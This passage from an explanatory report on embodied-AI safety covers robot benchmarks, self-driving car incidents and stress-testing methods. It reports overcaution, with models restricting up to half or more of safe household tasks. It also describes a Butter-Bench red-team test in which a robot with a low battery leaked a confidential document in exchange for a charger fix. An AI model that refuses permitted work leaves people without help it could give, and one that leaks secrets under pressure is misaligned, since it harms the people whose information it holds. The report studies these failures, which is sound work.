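The researchers then passed the first copy's answer to the planning copy. Pointing out the hazard this way raised Qwen 3 VL 32B's average from 19.7% to 32.5%, but the model still left many hazards in place. For misused appliances, such as a microwave with metal inside, its score rose from 0.7% to 71.1%, while for fire hazards it fell from 71.2% to 43.7%.

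This seems to contradict Lu and colleagues' finding in IS-Bench that the better models usually complied with the safety conditions once they were given them. The two studies used different models and different instructions. The most explicit prompt in IS-Bench required the plan to meet the safety conditions, while the planning copy in SafetyALFRED was given another model's assessment of the scene, which could be wrong. A model may be more likely to deal with a hazard when the instructions make doing so part of the task.

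### Caution as a failure

A model that refused every request would look safe, so a safety test also has to count the safe tasks the model blocks. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) does this by letting a model choose from up to six responses: proceed, refuse, ask for missing information, proceed under stated constraints, recover from a failure by itself, or hand over to a human.

The snapshot track has 1,092 tasks with one image each and allows the first four responses. The trajectory track has 540 tasks with two to eight images in order and allows all six. A complete answer needs the right response, the right account of the risk and a workable next action. The table gives percentages for snapshots, then trajectories. "Safe tasks restricted" counts tasks that the model restricted although the robot could simply have done them. "Needed safeguards omitted" counts tasks where the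 model proceeded although it should have refused, asked, added constraints or called a human.

| Model | Complete answers | Safe tasks restricted | Needed safeguards omitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1 / 61.5 | 49.2 / 42.1 | 4.6 / 3.4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8 / 57.2 | 41.7 / 26.3 | 6.5 / 7.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.8 / 37.0 | 75.4 / 52.6 | 1.2 / 10.2 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 37.3 / 13.1 | 1.9 / 47.4 | 64.7 / 23.2 |

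Claude Opus 5.5 has the best overall scores and rarely omits a safeguard, but it restricts about half of the safe snapshot tasks. Ambiguous examples do not explain this, because independent experts who labelled a sample without seeing the reference answers accepted a second response for only about 5% of the safe tasks. A household robot this cautious would keep interrupting people over chores like slicing a cucumber, and they might learn to ignore its warnings.

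Training can make the problem worse. Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 40,000 safety examples, which raised its rate of complete answers by about 14 to 15 percentage points on both tracks. The model stopped agreeing to harmful requests altogether, but it handed a human 55.6% of the failures it could have fixed itself, up from 7.1%.

The newest models also have trouble turning a correct judgement into a workable plan. When a trajectory called for constraints and GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and identified the right risk, its handling still failed in 27.1% of cases. For example, it might propose an unsuitable next step or leave out most of the needed precautions.

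These tests used images from AI-generated video, and no robot carried out the answers. The wording of some questions also gives away the answer. On snapshots, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.3% from the instruction alone and 50.3% when it could see the image.

### Repeated runs and newer models

A model may choose safety in one run and the task in the next. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) ran each navigation prompt 100 times per model. In one prompt, a building is on fire and the model has to choose one of four directions. All five models picked the exit every time. When the researchers added that the user's important thesis materials were elsewhere in the building, Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in only 67 of 100 runs. It sent the user to the materials in 32 runs, and in one run to a server room that was not in the description of the building.

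The model could evidently identify the exit, but an irrelevant detail was enough to change its choice. Someone who ran the harder prompt three times would have a 30% chance of seeing three correct answers. SafetyALFRED reports a single run per model with the randomness turned off, so it cannot show this kind of variation. The fire test is also limited, because it is one multiple-choice question with no robot involved.

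The older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit in all 100 runs of the harder prompt, so a newer model can be worse at a particular safety decision. EmbodiSafety shows more general progress. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of complete answers is 15 percentage points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on snapshot tasks and 25 points higher on trajectory tasks. It also restricts fewer safe tasks, though it still gets about four in ten tasks wrong.

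Robots may not benefit from this progress straight away. Sharrock and colleagues note that robot companies plan with much smaller models than the leading ones, partly because smaller models respond faster. The company Figure, for example, uses a model with 7 billion parameters. On EmbodiSafety's snapshots, Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, went ahead in 64.7% of the cases that needed a safeguard.

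### A robot with a failing battery

Butter-Bench puts language models in charge of a real robot, a small wheeled machine with a camera and a tray. The robot is simple enough to run without a VLA model, so the results reflect the language models' planning. The six tasks include finding a delivery, working out which bag contains butter, and taking butter to someone who has left their desk. Each model attempted each task five times.

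Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models, with 12 successes in 30 attempts, or 40%. Three people who steered the same robot through a web interface averaged 95%. With so few attempts, Gemini's true rate could be from about 23% to 59%, but the gap between the models and the people is too wide to be due to chance.

The models did worst on tasks that involved paying attention to people. None of the six noticed that the recipient had left the desk, and they waited for confirmation that someone had taken the butter in only 3 of 30 attempts. In one attempt, Grok 4 announced the delivery and started docking six seconds later. It may have given too much weight to the instruction not to bother busy people, or it may not have realised that anyone needed time to take the butter. One of the three people also failed to wait for confirmation.

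During testing, some models also tried to drive the robot down stairs, but stopped once the prompt mentioned that it had wheels. In one case, a model recognised that stairs were a hazard and tried to warn people about them. It moved the robot closer to photograph the stairs, but controlled it poorly and drove it over the edge.

The best-known episode from Butter-Bench is an unscored anecdote from early development. The robot's battery was running down, the charging dock had malfunctioned, and the model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, kept receiving the same instruction to dock. Its first two replies sensibly reported the failure and recommended that someone check the dock. After some 20 more attempts, it was announcing that the system had "achieved consciousness and chosen chaos" and producing pages of mock error messages, a therapy session for the robot and a musical about docking.

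Language models learn from a great deal of fiction about robots, and a prompt that resembles a familiar scene can lead them to repeat its script, so the docking episode is not evidence that the model panicked. When Sharrock and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro to "pass the butter", it answered with lines from a television cartoon about a butter-passing robot and did not do the task. They could not reproduce the docking episode with newer models. Claude Sonnet 4 only used more capital letters and emojis after each failed attempt.

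The incident inspired a deliberate test. The researchers let the battery run low, made the model believe that the charger was broken, and offered to fix it in exchange for information from a confidential document on an open laptop. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture of the screen, possibly without understanding that it was confidential. GPT-5 declined to share the text but told the person where the laptop was. Sharrock and colleagues describe individual conversations and give no failure rate or comparison with a full battery, so it is unclear whether the low battery affected either answer.

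### Hazards and true conflicts

The unsafe choices in these tests have different causes, so they need different remedies. GPT-4o missed most of the precautions in IS-Bench until the prompt spelled them out, so better perception or more explicit rules should help. In SafetyALFRED, models often identified a hazard and then carried on with the task, so a separate component that blocks the next step until the hazard is gone might work better than another rule. Neither remedy determines what a robot should do when every available action breaks a rule.

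Almost all the scored cases are hazards with an acceptable way out. Lu and colleagues had people check by hand that every IS-Bench scenario has a safe plan. In SafetyALFRED, one available action always removes the hazard, and the burning building has an exit. EmbodiSafety comes closest to having no acceptable way out, in cases that need a human, such as an autoclave (a steam steriliser) that stays locked after three attempts to open it. The right response there is to stop and call a technician, which delays the task but breaks no safety rule.

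One of Han and colleagues' map puzzles puts reaching the goal in conflict with caution. The model has to draw a route through a grid with some unknown squares, and it may decide whether those squares are passable. On one map, where a route exists that avoids the unknown squares, GPT-5 said in all 100 runs that it would treat them as impassable. On another map, every route to the goal crosses at least one unknown square, and the researchers accepted either such a route or the answer that no route exists.

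GPT-5 gave an acceptable answer in 93 of 100 runs on that map. It replied that no route exists in only 27 of them, so in the other 66 it must have drawn a route through an unknown square. Both answers were allowed. But on the easier map, where it could reach the goal without crossing unknown squares, it had avoided them in all 100 runs. Those runs alone would have given a misleading idea of how the model treats unknown squares.

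Refusing to move is an acceptable answer on a paper map, and calling a technician works for an autoclave, but neither would help the robot in the corridor, which has only a second to act. IS-Bench can't currently include a case like the corridor, because nothing in its simulator moves unless the robot moves it.

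## What have self-driving cars shown about conflicting constraints?

Self-driving cars have the longest public record of any embodied AI systems, and like the robot in the corridor, they often have only a second or two to act. When one injures someone or keeps breaking a traffic law, investigators and the company may publish what its software did. In each of the four cases below, two reasonable requirements conflicted. The conflict explains some cases better than others, and sometimes a perception error or a missing rule explains more.

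### Uber in Tempe: braking in time without false alarms

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along a dry, lit road in Tempe, Arizona, with an operator behind the wheel. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates accidents, published a timeline of the software's decisions in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

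Uber wanted its self-driving car to brake for hazards but not to make extreme manoeuvres because of false alarms, so it limited how hard the car could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly the braking could build up (5 metres per second cubed). If avoiding a collision required more than that, the software held off braking for one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. After that second, it braked as hard as its limits allowed, but only if this would still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a collision less severe.

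The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, and later a bicycle, and it discarded the record of her movement each time the label changed. It treated unknown objects as stationary and could not predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. It predicted that she would be in the car's path only 1.2 seconds before impact, and it delayed braking for one second of that time.

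That second mattered less than the delay before it. A rough calculation from the speeds in the NTSB's timeline suggests that if the car had started braking at once, within Uber's limits, it would still have hit her at about 35 mph. Uber later allowed braking to build up four times as quickly, which would have reduced the impact speed to about 23 mph. Recognizing the danger earlier would have helped far more. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified her and begun controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. Braking promptly did conflict with avoiding false alarms, and Uber gave this as the reason for the one-second delay, but poor perception and prediction had already used up most of the time available to brake.

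The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's distraction by her phone. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators.

The car's two braking systems also conflicted. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and partly because the brake controller had no rule for which command to apply if both systems sent one. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming perfect sensors. With Volvo's emergency braking on, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

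Uber's fleet had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met pedestrians crossing mid-block and trained for them. But on those trips an operator was there to step in, so the record was evidence about the car and the operator together. Uber had also switched from two operators per car to one the previous autumn, so some of the record was evidence about cars with two operators.

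After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and let the car brake hard even when braking could only soften a collision. It also changed the software to keep an object's movement history when its label changed and to account for people crossing mid-block. Volvo's emergency braking now stayed on, with rules for which system had priority. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but it had also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph, so this is weak evidence about false alarms at the original speed.

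### Cruise in San Francisco: clearing the road or staying still

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped. It then started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

After a collision, pulling over clears the road and makes a second crash less likely, but moving the car could injure someone underneath it. Cruise's software chose between pulling over and making an emergency stop according to the type of collision. When a Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged a pedestrian, the software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, according to Exponent, an engineering firm Cruise hired to examine the crash. The IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* reports that this error led the car to pull over instead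 of making an emergency stop. Fox Business's *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that Exponent found the software was also wrong about where the pedestrian and the car were.

Exponent's explanation is therefore mainly about perception, and calling the case a constraint conflict is an interpretation. That interpretation is still useful because the choice between pulling over and staying still depended on information that is unreliable just after a crash. The car had correctly detected and tracked the woman before the other driver hit her. A more cautious rule would have kept the car still until it had located her, since blocking a lane for several minutes is much less harmful than driving over someone.

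Ordinary trips could not have revealed the problem, since the car uses this rule only after a collision. To find it in advance, testers would have had to stage a collision that left a dummy under the car. Public information about how Cruise tested the manoeuvre is limited. Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, notes that Exponent's published analysis is redacted and that the accompanying law-firm report deals mostly with who knew what and when. The law-firm report also leaves assessing the quality of Cruise's safety processes to engineering experts, according to a summary by the software engineer Dan Luu.

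In November 2023, Cruise recalled its cars to change how they respond after a crash. California had already suspended the company's driverless permits. The state said this was partly because Cruise had failed to disclose the dragging when it met officials the next morning. The chief executive resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

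### Waymo and school buses: making way or waiting

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo in Atlanta stopped for such a bus, then drove around the front of it and down the other side while children were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation the following month. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged that similar incidents had very likely happened before, because Waymo's cars had passed 100 million miles in July and were adding about 2 million a week.

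Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (December 2025) comes closest of the four to plainly describing conflicting constraints. The cars had to wait for a school bus that was loading, but they also had to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Sometimes the system classified a waiting car as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to clear the path.

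A bus that is letting children off is not usually about to move, so the car could have met both requirements by staying where it was. The software wrongly predicted that the bus was about to move, and then ranked making way above waiting. Either a correct prediction or a correct ranking would have prevented the behaviour.

The rule about priority vehicles already existed, but Waymo said the behaviour appeared only after a software release of 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The 100 million miles driven before then could not have revealed a conflict that this release created. An engineer reviewing the update might have seen no reason to retest the school-bus rules, because the update did not change them.

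Waymo's engineers traced the fault in October, and the company updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The update in effect corrected the ranking of two rules, so the software no longer ranked making way above waiting for a school bus. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. It told Axios that it believed its fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service around schools (*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

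The violations continued, and the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 24 by mid-January 2026, including one on 12 January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. But the NTSB's preliminary account of the 12 January incident, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), points to a different cause. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past, as did five human-driven vehicles. The assistant's wrong answer can explain the car's violation without any conflict between rules.

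In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 cars to determine whether the recall had fixed the problem. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete. In one Austin incident, a car paused and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

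It is hard to judge whether the fix worked, partly because NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The faulty release was in wide use for only about two months before the update, and the period afterwards was much longer, so most incidents could fall after the fix even if they became rarer. The lack of citations since March is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time and police do not see every violation. The update may well have fixed the ranking error while other causes, such as the remote assistant's mistake, kept producing the same dangerous behaviour.

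### Waymo in the power cut: asking for help or keeping moving

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights across the city. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo gave its account in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Its cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion.

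As a hypothetical example, suppose the assistants can answer 40 requests a minute. At 35 requests a minute, cars wait only briefly. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 every minute, even though each car behaves just as it did on a quiet day. After an hour, 600 cars are waiting and a new request takes 15 minutes.

This case can be interpreted as a conflict between caution at a dark signal and the need to keep the road clear. Waymo described a backlog, which a shortage of assistants would mostly explain, and more assistants would have shortened the waits without changing the cars' priorities. But Waymo had still decided how long a car should wait in an intersection for an answer. That decision in effect ranked caution against keeping the road clear, whether or not anyone thought of it that way.

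Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its deployment and said they had worked in smaller power cuts. Testing one car at one dark signal would also have shown them working. The problem arose because many cars needed help for the same reason, so treating each trip as an independent trial would have been misleading. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, and a system that handles each car separately may struggle to untangle them.

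Waymo paused its service during the power cut and had cars pull over and park before returning them to depots in waves. It then began giving the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also makes the cars less cautious, so they need to recognise dark signals correctly without a person checking.

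### A good average and a recurring failure

When another Waymo passed a school bus in Austin, the company told a local television station that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* presents this reply alongside Waymo's refusal of the school district's request to stop operating while school buses were running.

Waymo's low overall crash rate is compatible with its trouble with school buses. At 2 million miles a week, its cars drove roughly 18 million miles between the wide release of the faulty software and the end of the update. Twelve citations over that distance is about one per 1.5 million miles, though some violations surely went uncited. None of the 12 involved a collision, so they did not affect the crash statistics. Judging the danger to schoolchildren would require the number of violations per stopped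 bus encountered, for both Waymo's cars and human drivers.

Waymo might do well even on that comparison, since five human-driven vehicles passed the bus on 12 January. But the human drivers each made a separate mistake, whereas a software fault can affect thousands of cars in the same way. Because the cars share software, Waymo can also correct them all within two weeks, or keep them out of a situation they handle badly. For example, when it found that its cars might drive into closed construction zones on freeways, it restricted freeway driving until it could develop a fix, according to a recall notice from NHTSA. In another recall, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

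Waymo's average safety record supports keeping the service running, but it doesn't show that the risk around school buses was acceptable. Waymo could argue that withdrawing its cars during school hours would put more people into human-driven cars, which crash more often. That is a fair objection to a citywide ban, but a weaker one to keeping the cars off streets with school buses for a few hours a day until they handle the buses reliably.

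### How much carries over to homes and hospitals

Conflicts between constraints are unusually easy to find and settle on roads. The law already ranks many of the requirements, and anyone who sees a car pass a loading school bus knows that this is wrong. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record these violations. The police issue citations, regulators can demand an explanation, and Waymo owns its whole fleet and can update or withdraw it. The cars also drive on mapped streets with marked lanes and standard signals.

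A home has few of these advantages. One family may want the robot to interrupt a phone call if a pan is smoking, while another has told it never to enter the study. Nobody has written down which instruction comes first, and no inspector will notice if the robot gets it wrong. Hospitals have more rules and witnesses, but those rules can also conflict, as when a robot must keep a doorway clear and stay beside a patient. Even on roads, written rules were an incomplete guide. Arizona law required pedestrians to yield outside crosswalks, and Uber's software had no provision for people who crossed there anyway.

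Home robots have the advantage of carrying far less kinetic energy than cars. A two-tonne car at 39 mph carries about 300 kilojoules, while a 50-kilogram robot moving at 1 metre per second carries 25 joules, about 12,000 times less. Such a robot can usually stop within a metre. The danger often comes instead from its task, such as carrying boiling water or supporting someone's weight.

This also makes stopping a less dependable fallback. Suppose a hospital robot is helping a patient to stand when the patient slips, and holding on would exceed the robot's force limit. If it lets go, the patient falls, and if it grips harder, it may bruise or break an arm. Stopping leaves the patient hanging in its grip. A robot that never touches people could avoid this dilemma, but it couldn't help patients to stand.

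Developers of a care robot can therefore learn little from the cars' crash rates or particular rankings, but they can learn more from how the cars failed. They can check whether a new prediction model changes the situations in which old rules conflict, as happened with the school buses. They can also test what the robot does after it has hurt someone, and whether human helpers can cope when every robot on a ward calls them at once.

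## What can stress and adversarial testing find?

A stress test deliberately puts a robot in difficult conditions so that testers don't have to wait for a rare failure to happen by chance. In adversarial testing, a person or program chooses the conditions to make the robot fail. Most of this work takes place in simulators, where collisions can't injure anyone.

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) reviews search methods for systems too complicated to analyse from the inside. Testers may want to know whether the system can fail, how it would most probably fail, or how often, and each question needs a different search.

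### Searching for the smallest margin

Falsification is the search for a single run that breaks a stated requirement. Testers first write the requirement in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For the robot in the corridor, the rule about keeping half a metre from a person becomes

always (*d* ≥ 0.5),

where *d* is the distance to the person in metres. A deadline uses a different operator, as in "eventually, within 60 seconds, the robot is at the shelf".

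A computer can then score every run by its margin, which specialists call robustness. For an "always" rule, the margin is the smallest value of *d* − 0.5 during the run. For an "eventually" rule, it is the largest value. If two rules must both hold, the lower margin counts, and if either is enough, the higher one does. Under the "always" rule, a run in which the person comes no closer than 0.9 metres scores 0.4. If the person comes within 0.45 metres, the run scores −0.05, which is a violation.

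Searching with margins is much faster than running random trials that record only pass or fail. Suppose the testers can vary the person's walking speed and when she enters the corridor. If raising her speed from 0.6 to 0.7 metres per second cuts the margin from 0.4 to 0.25, an optimiser tries 0.8 next. It stops when the margin falls below zero, giving the engineers a failing run to replay and study.

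An optimiser that accepts only changes that lower the margin can get stuck where every small change raises it, even though a combination with a much lower margin exists elsewhere. Simulated annealing, a common remedy, sometimes accepts a higher margin to escape. Other methods extend runs step by step from states already reached, or use reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses the disturbances.

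The way testers define the margin can also mislead the search. One of Corso and colleagues' examples is a rule that two aircraft must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Since either separation is enough, the margin is whichever is larger, the horizontal distance beyond 500 feet or the vertical distance beyond 100 feet. At 900 feet horizontally and 150 feet vertically, it is 400 feet. Bringing the aircraft to the same height would be more dangerous but leave the margin at 400 feet, so the margin doesn't steer the optimiser towards that change. Rescaling the two distances helps, but testers need to know the range of each in advance.

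### Looking for the likeliest failure

Falsification often finds failures that hardly matter, because almost any vehicle will crash if another swerves into it at the last moment. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) instead searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure.

The testers supply a model of how likely each disturbance is, such as a gust of wind or a pedestrian's change of pace. A reinforcement learning program chooses the disturbances. It receives a large reward if it causes a failure, and otherwise a penalty that grows with how far it was from causing one. The reward at every step also includes the logarithm of the chosen disturbance's probability. These logarithms add up to the logarithm of the whole sequence's probability, so a likelier failure earns a higher total. For example, two disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each,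 or 0.01 together, earn a higher total than a single disturbance with a probability of 0.001.

Lee and colleagues applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. They searched 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft and found a near collision in 18. In one, a pilot took five seconds to respond to an instruction to climb. The aircraft crossed in altitude during that time, so the other aircraft was above when the pilot began to climb.

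The 18% does not measure how often failures would occur in practice, because the encounters began in positions likely to lead to trouble and the search then made them worse. Some of the failures it found would also be very rare, such as one that combined an unusually fast turn with a fast descent. In large sets of simulated encounters, ACAS X cut the probability of a near collision by 17% to 54% compared with the system it was to replace.

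*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to self-driving cars and replaced the earlier tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which found failures that were more likely to occur. But Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, noted that the method tended to find crashes the car could not have avoided and to repeat the same types. When they built knowledge of driving into the reward, the search found a wider range of failures.

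One version of the method can test software updates by running the old and new systems side by side and searching for events in which only the new one fails. This could have exposed the school-bus fault in Waymo's August 2025 update before release, if the simulator had included stopped school buses.

### Estimating a rare failure rate

Importance sampling lets testers make dangerous situations common in the test and still estimate how often the robot will fail in service. They reweight the results as in the earlier hospital example, except that they choose the test mixture on purpose. The estimated failure rate is the sum of the weights of the failed runs, divided by the total number of runs.

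Suppose the corridor robot meets a conflict on 1 trip in 1,000, mishandles 1 conflict in 10 and makes no other serious mistakes. Its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, and a test of 1,000 ordinary trips has a 90% chance of containing no failure. The testers instead stage a conflict on half of their 1,000 trips and record 50 failures. Conflicts are 500 times as common in the test as in service, so each failure has a weight of 0.002. The estimate is

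50 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0001,

which is the true rate. Chance would typically shift the estimate by about 14% in either direction. Ordinary trips would give the same precision only after about 526,000 of them.

The calculation depends on knowing how common conflicts are. If they occur on 1 trip in 200, the true failure rate is five times the estimate. Ordinary trips are half as common in the test as in service, so each one counts double in the estimate. A single collision on an ordinary trip would raise the estimate from 0.01% to 0.21%. Even 500 ordinary trips without a collision are consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6% on such trips. Importance sampling reduces the testing needed only for dangers that testers already know to focus on.

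The ideal test would contain only failures, in the proportions they occur in real use, but designing it would require already knowing every failure. Practical methods approximate it by repeatedly running a batch of tests, keeping the runs that came closest to failure, and shifting the next batch towards similar conditions.

In a 2023 *Nature* study, Feng and colleagues at the University of Michigan used importance sampling to test self-driving cars. They trained simulated drivers to behave normally most of the time and to make a dangerous manoeuvre at selected moments. Most moments on the road contain no danger, so they removed the uneventful ones from the training data. They then drove a real car on test tracks while its software received the simulated traffic as if it were there. They reported that this estimated the car's safety 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would.

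The university's test centre, Mcity, later used such traffic in a two-part safety assessment. A car must first handle a set of basic driving situations and then drive among simulated drivers, some of them dangerous. The resulting crash rate is only as accurate as the model of normal traffic behind it, and it leaves out any kind of crash that the model cannot produce.

### Testing inside a learned simulator

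Household robots are harder to simulate than cars because someone has to model every object, including cloth, liquids and human hands. Developers have begun to use video-generating models instead. The model receives a camera image and the robot's next movements and generates the images that should follow. The robot's policy reacts to those images with new movements, and the loop continues without a physical robot.

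*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares a simulator's predictions for eight versions of a two-armed robot's policy with more than 1,600 trials on real robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the robots achieved. It also correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would reduce success more than a changed background would.

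The researchers then searched for unsafe behaviour by using an image editor to add hazards to pictures of the robot's table. They used a language model to select scenes in which the danger depended on what the robot did. The simulated robot touched a human hand next to a red block when told to grab the block quickly. It also closed a laptop with scissors still inside when told to shut it. The real robot behaved in the same unsafe way when the team recreated both scenes with physical props.

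This is good evidence that learned simulators can reveal hazards before anyone gets hurt. The team reported examples without a detection rate, so it is unclear how many hazards the simulators miss. The simulated episodes lasted only 8 seconds, and objects sometimes appeared out of nowhere while the robot was handling something else.

Other groups have measured how well learned simulators rank policies. In *RoboWorld*, Jeon, Ye and colleagues (2026) ran eight policies through 4,186 simulated episodes, and a language model scored each episode from 0 to 5 for task progress. The policies' average scores correlated at 0.989 with their results on real robots. *SC3-Eval* (Tseng, Hussein and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.929 over seven policies that clear a table. The correlation was 0.984 on the task the simulator was trained on and 0.870 when the researchers swapped the destinations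 of the dishes and the rubbish.

Learned simulators tend to show success where the real robot would have failed. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li et al., 2026) describes objects that rise with the gripper after it has missed them. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang et al., 2026) points to the training data, which consist mostly of successful demonstrations and so contain few missed grasps to learn from.

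Li and colleagues altered recorded movements so that some grasps would miss, and asked people to inspect the resulting videos. Objects responded implausibly to the robot in 48% of them. Further training that penalised such defects reduced this to 6%. In a separate test with four policies, the average error in the predicted success rate was 7.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 for another model. That other model erred most where the policies rarely succeeded. Its fitted trend implies that a policy that always failed would appear to succeed about 9% of the time. The correct outcomes in this test came from a conventional simulator, so the errors on real robots could be larger.

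### Why a high correlation does not validate a harm rate

In Jeon and colleagues' study, task progress in the simulator had a correlation of 0.989 with progress in the real world. Developers can use such a simulator to choose between policies, but the correlation doesn't show that its estimates of rare harm are accurate, because a robot can make full progress on a task while hurting someone. The correlation for success rate was lower, at 0.901, and with only eight policies, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.98.

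Correlation also doesn't detect consistent errors. If eight policies succeed 10%, 20% and so on up to 80% of the time in the real world, and their simulated success rates are half those figures, the correlation is 1. It would also be 1 if a simulator underestimated every policy's injury rate by half.

Rare events barely affect an average. A simulator could reproduce every ordinary episode perfectly but make a person's hand vanish whenever the gripper touches it. If such contact occurred in 1 episode in 1,000, the error would change each policy's success rate by at most 0.1 percentage points, and the correlation would stay close to 1. Yet the simulator's estimate of the injury rate would be zero. A test may also have too few episodes to include a rare event. If a harmful event happened once in 10,000 episodes, the 4,186 in *RoboWorld* would have only about a 34% chance of including at least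 one.

The hand is an invented example, but Jeon and colleagues found that their simulator failed mainly during contact, when objects could disintegrate or change shape. The language model that scored the videos gave about one point more on average than people did in the roughly 100 episodes they checked, and it sometimes marked a task complete when almost nothing in the scene had changed. Tseng and colleagues stop a simulated run when the generated images no longer match the robot's commanded movements. That removes unreliable results, but it could also remove collisions if the images tend to stop matching on impact.

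Jeon and colleagues also tested their policies in generated scenes such as a mine tunnel and an operating theatre. The scores in these scenes correlated at 0.970 with real results from ordinary settings. They take this as a sign that the simulator could check policies before deployment in such places. But they did not test robots in a real mine or operating theatre, so the correlation shows only that the policies' ranking hardly changed when the generated surroundings changed.

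Validating a harm estimate would require matched pairs of simulated and real episodes that include harmful contact with dummies or force sensors. In *GigaWorld-1*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) take a step toward this by checking whether each simulated episode ends the same way as the real one. They found that how accurately the simulator responded to the robot's actions over a long episode mattered more than how realistic its pictures were. But the outcomes they compare are task successes and failures, not injuries.

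### How a weak opponent beat the best Go programs

An adversarial search can find failures even in a system whose average performance is excellent. The program KataGo plays the board game Go far better than any human. In 2023, Wang, Gleave and colleagues reported that an opponent trained solely to beat KataGo won more than 97% of its games against the program running at superhuman settings.

The opponent that beat KataGo was weak enough at Go to lose to an amateur. It won by getting KataGo to form a ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured while KataGo did not respond to the threat. The same trick worked on other leading programs, and a strong human player learned to use it without a computer's help. Millions of games against strong opponents had not exposed the weakness, because those opponents had no reason to play that way.

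Defences have helped only partly. In 2024, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three: training on hand-built examples of the trap, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. The first two protected well against known attacks. But newly trained opponents beat the three defended programs in about 91%, 81% and 78% of games respectively, mostly with new variations on the ring.

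These percentages show that excellent average performance sets no useful limit on how badly a system can do in a particular situation. They also suggest that after developers fix a fault, testers should search for similar faults as well as replay the original case. The percentages don't predict failure rates in service, because a robot's surroundings usually aren't designed to make it fail. But some people will try to manipulate robots through their instructions, so developers need to test for attacks as well as accidents.

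### When a search finds nothing

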